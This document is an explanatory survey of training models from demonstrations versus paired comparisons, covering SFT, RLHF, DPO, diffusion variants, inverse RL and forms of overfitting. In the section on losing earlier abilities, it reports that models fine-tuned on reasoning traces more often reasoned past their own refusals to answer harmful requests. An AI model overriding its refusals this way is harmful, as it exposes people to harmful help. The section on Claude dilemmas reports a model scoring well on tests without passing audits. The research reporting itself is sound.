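# Learning preferences from good examples alone: inverse reinforcement learning and max-margin training as alternatives to paired comparisons

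## Demonstrations, comparisons and how models are trained on each

A generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it learns to reproduce a very large body of text or images that includes both good and bad work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Developers then train the model further on a much smaller set of data that records what people want. They mostly use two kinds of such data.

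A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrates demonstrations and paired comparisons with the same prompt, in which a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration is an output offered as an example of what is wanted, with no worse output beside it. In the tutorial, it is an answer that advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely, explain it and promise a new date, and includes a short draft of the reply. The paired comparison adds a curt answer (say you were busy, professors have to deal with it) and a label marking the polite one as better.

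The demonstration shows that one particular letter is a good answer, but not why. The apology, the new deadline, the salutation and the length all appear together, and nothing in the data separates the features that matter from the incidental ones. The demonstration also doesn't rank the alternatives, because a slightly stiff letter and a rude one are both absent from the data.

The comparison supplies one such contrast, between polite and curt. But its label only ranks the two answers, so it would be the same if both were poor or both excellent. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of training image generators on pairs in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*. A choice between two good pictures may reveal little, since both already meet the standard, and a choice between two bad ones gives the model no positive example to learn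 from.

Demonstrations and comparisons also tend to come from different sources. A demonstration may be written by an expert or a stronger model, or it may already exist. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) mentions doctors' prescriptions matched to patient records and the transcripts of skilled customer-support agents. For comparisons, developers usually sample two answers from the model under training and ask a person to pick one. The pairs therefore resemble what the model actually produces, including its faults, whereas a demonstration may be very different from anything the model would write. But Sun and van der Schaar stress that two answers from the same model can be hard to tell apart, which makes the labels noisy. Researchers disagree about which kind of data costs less to collect.

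### Raising the probability of a good answer

The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. A reward function $r(x,y)$ assigns each output a number for how good it is. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the policy should not move too far from it.

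A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

The model computes every factor anyway in order to write, and multiplying them is cheap. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses this directly. Its loss, which training tries to make small, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrations:

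$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

One way to train a model on a demonstration is to have it predict each word of the answer from the question and the words before it. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the answer is "The color of the sky is blue". The model must predict "The" from the question, then "color" from the question and "The", and so on to the end. Roboticists call the same procedure behavioural cloning.

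Suppose there are only two possible answers to the student, and the starting model gives the polite one with probability 0.2 and the curt one with probability 0.8. The SFT loss on the polite answer is $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$. The loss would fall to 0.69 at probability 0.5, and to zero only if the model always gave the polite answer. When the data contain many answers to similar prompts, the loss is lowest when the policy gives each answer as often as the expert does. Formally, SFT minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution to the policy's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

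Probabilities must sum to one, so when SFT makes the polite answer more likely, it must make other answers less likely. In this limited sense, every answer outside the data serves as a negative example. But the loss does not depend on which of those answers become less likely, so the stiff letter may lose as much probability as the rude one.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from a comparison, developers need a rule that connects a hidden quality score to a visible choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

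$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. One way to derive the formula is to assume that a person perceives each answer's true reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, this gives exactly the sigmoid.

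If the polite answer has a reward of 2.0 and the curt one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$. The model therefore predicts that about 82 of 100 people would choose the polite answer. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt, and collecting more of them cannot show whether the better answer is good in absolute terms.

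A developer who does not know the rewards can estimate them by training a second network, the reward model, to make the recorded choices probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. With the numbers above, a label in favour of the polite answer costs 0.20 and a label in favour of the curt one costs 1.70, so surprising labels push the rewards harder.

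The model assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality. Zeng and colleagues show how easily this assumption fails when several people do the labelling. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst: the first ranks them 3, 1, 2, the second 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer answer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No assignment of rewards can reproduce all three majority preferences. Demonstrations avoid this assumption, though averaging over several experts who disagree raises a similar doubt about whose standard the trained model is learning.

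### Pursuing the reward without leaving the reference model

Once a reward function exists, the policy could simply be pushed to whatever scores highest. That is dangerous, because a learned reward is accurate only near the outputs it came from, and because the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for training on comparisons with a separate reward model, therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model:

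$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning can search for the best policy by trial and error, but the problem also has an exact solution on paper, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one expectation, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimize

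$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It fails only in not summing to one, and dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. The expression is then the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the repaired distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same. Hence the optimum:

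$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer reweighted according to its reward. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the polite answer gets weight $0.2 \times e^{2} \approx 1.48$ and the curt one $0.8 \times e^{0.5} \approx 1.32$. Their sum is $Z \approx 2.80$, so the polite answer's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.53. Halving $\beta$ raises it to 0.83. SFT on the same polite answer would have raised it to 1, because SFT has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Under the best policy, an answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

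The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ takes a single addition to compute for two answers, but summing over every possible text is infeasible.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid the sum. Solve the formula for the optimum for the reward instead of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. The toy numbers confirm it: $\log(0.528/0.2)$ is 0.97, $\log(0.472/0.8)$ is $-0.53$, and the gap is 1.5, exactly the difference in reward that went in. One can therefore let the policy supply the reward. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ for the score that the policy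 implies for an answer, and put it into the preference loss in place of the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

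DPO has become routine. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of open Arabic-centred models, describes training on more than 200,000 chosen and rejected answers, and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among other models whose developers used DPO. For some of the Jais data, the model responded to regenerated instructions, and a stronger model criticized each response and wrote a preferred one, which is close to a demonstration for that instruction.

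DPO also depends on good examples because, in practice, it uses comparisons to refine a model already trained on demonstrations. Its reference model has normally been through SFT, and where no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the winning answers alone.

The DPO loss constrains the gap between the two answers in a comparison, but probability can still move to answers outside it. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three answers, of which the reference model produces only the first two. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The loss is lowest when the second answer has probability zero and the first keeps some, even if most of the probability has moved to the third, which the data do not cover. The exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective gives the third answer no probability, because it scales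 each answer's reference probability and the third answer's is zero. Large models do not behave like this toy case, but it shows why ranked negatives do not guarantee that a model will avoid drifting toward answers missing from the comparisons.

### Why image generators need a detour

Most image generators are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe that later work builds on. Take a clean image $x_0$, pick at random one of $T$ noise levels (they used 1,000), and mix in random noise $\epsilon$ to get a degraded image $x_t$. Then ask the network to predict the noise that went in, and penalize the squared error:

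$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2.$$

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step until a clean image remains. This process does not yield the probability of the finished image. Many sequences of noisy intermediates could end in the same picture, and its probability is the integral over all of them, $p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T})\, dx_{1:T}$, which is intractable. Ho and colleagues trained on a bound on the probability instead, and got their best images from the simplified form above. An alternative treats generation as a smooth, reversible flow, which has a formula for the probability. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains that one term of this formula takes a lot of computation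 to evaluate exactly for large images, and that the result is typically approximate in any case.

SFT still works despite this difficulty, by fine-tuning on the good images with the same noise-prediction loss. DPO is harder to apply because it needs the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which a diffusion model does not provide. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, derives the usual workaround, Diffusion-DPO. It replaces the probability of the image with an upper bound on the loss that splits into single denoising steps, each of which compares squared errors. Training then rewards the policy for predicting the noise better than the reference model does on the preferred image, and worse on the rejected one.

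*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that penalizing the rejected image too hard can also worsen the preferred one, so the gap between them widens while both deteriorate. The Bradley–Terry formula considers only how the two images compare, which looks harmless on paper but causes a problem here in practice.

### Three things called learning from positives

Researchers use "learning from positive examples alone" to mean quite different things. The simplest meaning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the good examples and includes no other outputs in the loss. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that this produces a model that reproduces expert work, but no explicit objective that anyone could inspect or use to choose among new candidates.

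Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour comes out best. The data contain only good examples, but a reward that is equally high for every answer would be useless. Under the optimal policy, the log-probability of a demonstration is $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, plus a fixed term for the reference model. Because $Z(x)$ includes the rewards of all the other answers, raising every reward equally doesn't make the demonstration more probable. According to Zeng and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning compares an answer with every possible answer, whereas RLHF compares it with one other. Enumerating every possible answer is infeasible, so practical methods sample some from the model.

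In the third usage, the sampled outputs serve as training data rather than as a way to estimate a sum. The developer pairs each demonstration with the model's own answer to the same prompt, labels the demonstration as preferred without anyone comparing the two, and applies a loss very similar to DPO's. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) is the best-known method of this type for text.

Many methods combine the last two, and their descriptions can mislead. Wu and colleagues write that their method for image generators eliminates the need for negative samples, but it only eliminates the need to collect them. One term of their loss is the SFT loss on the demonstrations, and the other pushes the model away from images it has generated itself, which they also call negative samples. This saves work, but it assumes that the expert's output is better than the model's, which a human label would have tested.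 The assumption is usually safe early in training but becomes less so as the model improves. When the model already does as well as the expert on a prompt, the method trains it against a good answer.

In an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues on summarizing Reddit posts, fine-tuning on only the winning summary of each pair did not significantly improve the SFT model it started from. DPO on the whole pairs produced summaries that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, so the losing summaries evidently carried useful information. But the winning summaries came from a similar model, not from experts, so the experiment does not show how much the model would have gained from better demonstrations. It also does not show whether negatives generated by the model itself could have replaced the ranked ones. It remains unclear how much a model can learn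 about what people want without ranked negatives, and what the developer must accept instead in overfitting to a small set of examples, computation, and unchecked assumptions.

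## Training directly on good examples and how it overfits

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations alone, and its best-known weakness is overfitting. In the textbook sense, a model overfits when its loss on the training examples keeps falling while its loss on similar, unseen examples starts to rise.

Fine-tuned language models also go wrong in ways this definition doesn't cover. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on worked solutions to the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. Throughout training, they also tested it on ARC-C, a set of unrelated school science questions.

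| Training step | Training loss | Held-out loss | MATH accuracy | ARC-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 1.88 | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 61.2% | 49.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 62.4% | 45.2% |

The held-out loss was lowest at step 1,000, which is where the textbook advice would be to stop. But accuracy in mathematics kept rising for another 4,000 steps, and by step 1,000 the model had already lost 14.6 of the 21.7 points it would lose in science. Khan and colleagues blame the lost abilities on a growing mismatch between the model and the reference solutions, which they measure by the held-out loss. In their figures, however, most of the decline came while that loss was still falling.

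Researchers use the word "overfitting" for at least four problems. A model may copy the surface features of the demonstrations but not what made them good. Its errors may compound once it reaches situations that no demonstration covers. It may lose abilities it had before, and its range of outputs may narrow. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

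### Copying the surface

At each position in a demonstration, SFT pushes the model to give the expert's token a probability of one and every other token zero. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that this treats the expert's token as the only correct one, although a different phrasing or order of steps would often work just as well. The demonstrations' style is also often easier to learn than their reasoning, because the same phrases recur in thousands of demonstrations while the reasoning differs between problems.

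Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same 20,480 mathematics solutions, each with a long reasoning trace. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, at first wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive paths. Its answers then became shorter and more accurate, and by the end of training it had improved in mathematics, coding and science. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, improved little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics, and kept writing long answers. Ren and colleagues conclude that it had learned the demonstrations' verbosity but not their method.

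They also varied the demonstrations. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 14.7% before training and 66.0% after training on the full solutions. When they removed the reasoning traces and trained it only on the final write-ups, it scored 17.0%. Training on traces from a toy game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised the score to 41.7%, although these traces contain almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. The model seems to have learned the habit of trying, checking and backtracking from them. Training on human-written solutions of mixed quality left the AIME score at 14.0% and cut the coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. A person's correct answer is not necessarily a good demonstration, because it may leave out steps that the model needs to learn.

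Anthropic researchers met a similar problem when training older Claude models to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments that tested these models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. One explanation is that a model can do well on cases like the test by recognizing the kind of case, whereas good advice has to include reasons that apply elsewhere. A developer who measures success only on prompts like the demonstrations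 cannot tell whether the model has learned the principle.

### Errors that compound

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the expert's text so far, but in use it continues its own text. An early mistake can therefore put it in a situation the expert never encountered, and so never showed how to recover from. Similarly, a driver who stays in the middle of the lane provides no examples of steering back from the edge.

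Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. In the situations that the expert reaches, the trained policy departs from the expert with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Until its first departure, the policy is in exactly those situations, so the probability that the first departure comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. After that the demonstrations guarantee nothing, and the policy may pay the full cost on all of the $T - t + 1$ steps that remain. If $J$ is the expected total cost, adding up the possibilities gives

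$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

If the policy departs from the expert once per thousand steps, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about 5 on a 100-step task and about 500 on a 1,000-step task. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. The bound describes the worst case, in which the policy never recovers, and the extra cost is smaller in many real tasks.

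Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy runs, the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and the developer adds these answers to the data and retrains the policy. The data then include recoveries from mistakes. But the expert has to take part throughout training, so existing records such as prescriptions or call transcripts are not enough.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic growth comes from how the classical bound holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer, not from imitation itself. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so $\varepsilon$ should fall.

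A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose that the developer chooses among $N$ policies, none of which acts at random, and that one of them is the expert's. Consider a policy that departs from the expert somewhere in the course of a run with probability greater than $p$. The chance that it nevertheless matches all $n$ demonstrations is at most $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. The chance that any such policy among the $N$ does so is at most $N e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives $p = \log(N/\delta)/n$, which does not contain $T$. If $R$ is the most that a whole run can cost, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

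$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) \;\le\; R\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the SFT loss. If there is a single verdict at the end, $R = 1$ and the bound does not grow with length. If every step can incur a penalty of 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows only in proportion to the length. In that case, with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra penalty is at most about 1.7 for 100 steps and 17 for 1,000.

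Both results are correct but rest on different assumptions. The newer bound assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy. If it cannot, some errors remain however many demonstrations the developer collects, and the quadratic bound still applies. The same parameters must also govern every step, so that what the model learns from step 3 helps at step 300. With a separate policy for each step, there would be $N^T$ combinations, whose logarithm is $T$ times larger, and the bound would be quadratic again. Finally, the expert must act predictably. If the expert's choices vary at random and every step can add to the loss, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the length.

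Language models share their parameters across steps, but they don't fit the last assumption well, because their demonstrations come from many writers who would have chosen different words. But people usually judge a chatbot's answer once, as a whole, which is the favourable case. Compounding error is probably a greater danger for agents that take hundreds of actions, each of which can do harm, than for a model that writes a single reply.

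### Losing earlier abilities

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular downloads, eight specialized in mathematics and eight in coding, and the team trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The fine-tuned models were much better at their own subjects. For example, average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 11.3% to 56.0%. But their scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

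That average is a plain mean of eleven measures, and it drops considerably, to 23.7 points, without the two from the nutrition models. After training on English meal descriptions, these models replied in the user's language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%, and often assigned nutritional values to inputs unrelated to food. Several of the other measures also depend on format, such as whether the answer begins with the required words, so some of the loss may be a habit the model applies everywhere rather than a lost ability. Tang and colleagues recover 94.2% of the lost general ability by showing the specialist's answer to the original model, which then writes the final reply, but each query needs two models.

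Training on demonstrations can also weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, even when the demonstrations contain only mathematics. Ren and colleagues found that models complied with harmful requests much more often after training on long reasoning traces. In 67.3% of the responses they examined, the model reasoned its way to answering, for instance by assuming that the purpose was educational. The figure was 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the traces. The persistence that helps a model solve hard problems may also lead it to override its own refusals.

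All of a model's abilities depend on the same parameters, so training on one task can disturb the rest. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They did dozens of runs with SFT and dozens with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially, most of all in mathematics.

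The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts. In a toy image-classification task that allowed full training runs, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the change in the parameters explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning and SFT move a model by different amounts. Suppose a model answers "4" with probability 0.2 and "four" with probability 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise the probability of both correct answers while keeping their ratio at two to one. The resulting policy is the closest to the original of all policies that are always right, at a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$. Demonstrations that always say "four" pull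 the model towards a policy at $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. That policy is also always right, but it is farther from the original because SFT moves the model towards whichever answers the demonstrations contain. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect policy.

In the toy task, where the correct labels closest to the original model can be calculated, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the SFT loss itself need not cause much forgetting if the demonstrations are close to what the model would have produced.

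On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the protection against forgetting came from on-policy data, not from lowering the probability of wrong answers, which reinforcement learning also does. They had the model sample its own answers and trained it only on the correct ones, and it forgot about as little as under GRPO. They also trained a model to prefer the fixed demonstrations to wrong answers from another model, and it forgot about as much as under SFT. Training on the model's own correct answers still requires a way to pick them out, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

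On-policy data may not be sufficient, either. *PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, compares two ways of training agents on the same expert demonstrations. SFT raised scores by 9.94 points on average in the training domains and lowered them by 9.48 points in others, such as science questions. In the other method, the model samples its own next action at selected points in a demonstration, and a checker rewards any acceptable action. This raised scores by 14.11 points in the training domains and 0.21 elsewhere, although SFT did better at fixing software bugs. An earlier version that rewarded only actions exactly matching the expert's was no better than SFT outside the training domains, even though the model sampled its own actions in that version too.

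Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, offer a mathematical reason why exact matching could do harm. In their model, a prompt is a vector $x$, every possible answer $a$ has a vector of weights $w_a$, and the policy gives the answer with the highest score $w_a \cdot x$. Suppose that "yes" and "yeah" have one meaning, and "no" and "nope" the other. The weights of each answer split into an average for its meaning, $\alpha$, and a remainder for its style, $\beta_a$. The model answers in the affirmative when

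$$(\alpha_{\text{yes}} - \alpha_{\text{no}})\cdot x \;+\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{yes, yeah}} \beta_a\cdot x \;-\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{no, nope}} \beta_a\cdot x \;>\; 0.$$

SFT and reinforcement learning move the $\alpha$ terms in the same direction. Under reinforcement learning, "yes" and "yeah" earn the same reward for correctness, so if their weights start out equal, they stay equal. But if an expert always writes "yes" and alternates between "no" and "nope", SFT separates the weights of "yes" and "yeah" while keeping those of "no" and "nope" together. This gives affirmative answers a style bonus that negative answers lack, which can lead the model to answer a borderline prompt incorrectly even though the expert was always right.

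Liang and colleagues prove that a model that starts out perfect on an old task can, for part of its training on a new one, make errors on both tasks if trained with SFT but on neither if trained with reinforcement learning. Their proof covers a linear classifier with fixed representations and exact gradients. It shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in large language models comes from style.

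### A narrower range of answers

When the training data contains many answers to similar prompts, SFT favours a policy as varied as the expert. But most datasets contain only one demonstration per prompt, so a large model trained on the same data many times can lower the loss by putting nearly all the probability on that demonstration and leaving little for other correct answers.

Khan and colleagues measured the effect on MATH by sampling many answers to each problem. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample, and pass@100 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 100 samples. Answer entropy is higher when the samples spread over more final answers.

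| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Majority vote | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1% | 62.0% | 56.0% | 2.45 |
| SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 0.85 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 63.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 1.35 |
| Trajectory-mixed supervision | 62.8% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 1.28 |

A model that was always right would have an entropy of zero, so the fall from 2.45 to 0.85 is not a fault in itself. Comparing the SFT model with the one trained by reinforcement learning is more informative. They are almost equally accurate on a single try, but with 100 tries the SFT model solves about eight percentage points fewer problems, though still more than it did before fine-tuning.

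The figures are also inconsistent, since majority-vote accuracy is higher than pass@100 for both SFT and reinforcement learning. This is impossible if both metrics come from the same 100 samples, because the majority answer can only be correct if at least one sample is. The two columns must use different samples or scoring, so small differences between them mean little.

Khan and colleagues propose trajectory-mixed supervision. They save ten versions of the model during an ordinary training run and have each one answer every prompt. They then train a fresh copy on one quarter reference solutions and three quarters saved answers. The method uses no reward, and nobody checks whether the saved answers are correct, yet it matches reinforcement learning on pass@100. This suggests that the narrowing comes from having a single target per prompt, and that a variety of plausible targets prevents much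 of it.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) report no such collapse in *InfoSFT*, where the output entropy of two Qwen mathematics models stayed high under SFT. This may be because they trained on 100,000 solutions only once, whereas Khan and colleagues trained until the loss on the training data was almost zero. But high entropy did not always mean better coverage. On problems from AMC, another mathematics competition, the share that the smaller model solved within eight tries fell from 63.4% to 54.4%, while on MATH problems it rose.

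### Whether reinforcement learning generalizes better

In 2025 Chu and colleagues summed up their comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Ren and colleagues argue that whether SFT generalizes depends on how long the training lasts, what the data contain and how capable the model is. When they trained for a single pass over their mathematics solutions, as an earlier study had, they also found little improvement and some losses outside mathematics. With more passes, performance on other subjects often dipped, then recovered and exceeded the original model's.

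In one comparison, they kept the number of updates at 640. A single pass in small batches raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 44.1% to 46.8%, while eight passes in larger batches raised it to 63.3%. Its score for following instructions, initially 64.2%, fell to 59.8% after the single pass but rose to 68.9% after the eight passes. Eight passes over 2,500 examples also beat one pass over 20,000 on most of the benchmarks. Scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, only when they trained for 16 passes at twice the usual learning rate without ever lowering it.

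These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, because the experiments measured different things. Shenfeld and colleagues measured what a model that already followed instructions lost in training, whereas Ren and colleagues mostly measured what models straight from pretraining, which had less to lose, gained. The demonstrations Ren and colleagues used were also unusually favourable. A larger model of the same family wrote them, so they were probably close to what the trained models might have produced, and a program discarded every solution with a wrong answer. When they compared SFT with GRPO on the same model, prompts and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They do not claim a general advantage for SFT, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward.

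Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a skill will carry over to a new setting either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five simulated environments, including a web shop and a household, and tested them in the other four. An agent with 7 billion parameters that learned household tasks improved by 65.4 points on those tasks and by an average of 3.1 points in the other four environments. After training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, the same model's score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

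### Giving tokens different weights

One family of remedies keeps the demonstrations and the basic form of SFT but changes how much each token counts. Let $q$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the demonstrated token. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that SFT is equivalent to a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model receives a reward of $1/q$ for producing that token and nothing otherwise. The reward is 2 for a token with a probability of 0.5, and 1,000 for one with a probability of 0.001. The least likely tokens therefore have a large influence, whether they reflect what the demonstration is meant to teach or just an accident of phrasing. An earlier method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's contribution by $q$, which makes the reward 1 for every token. But the model then hardly learns from unlikely tokens, which may be the ones the demonstrations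 were meant to teach.

InfoSFT looks for a weight between these extremes. Suppose that the expert would produce the demonstrated token with probability $p$. This is usually less than one, because other tokens would also do. An update of strength $u$ multiplies the token's probability by $e^u$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The divisor is $Z = q e^u + 1 - q$, and the KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the model's changes by

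$$\Delta = \log\!\big(q e^{u} + 1 - q\big) - p\,u.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q e^u / Z = p$. The left side is the token's new probability, so the best update raises it to the expert's probability and no further. Solving for $u$,

$$u^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the expert uses a token 30% of the time and the model uses it 10% of the time, then $u^* \approx 1.35$, and the update raises the model's probability for that token to exactly 30%. SFT on that demonstration would keep pushing the probability towards 100%.

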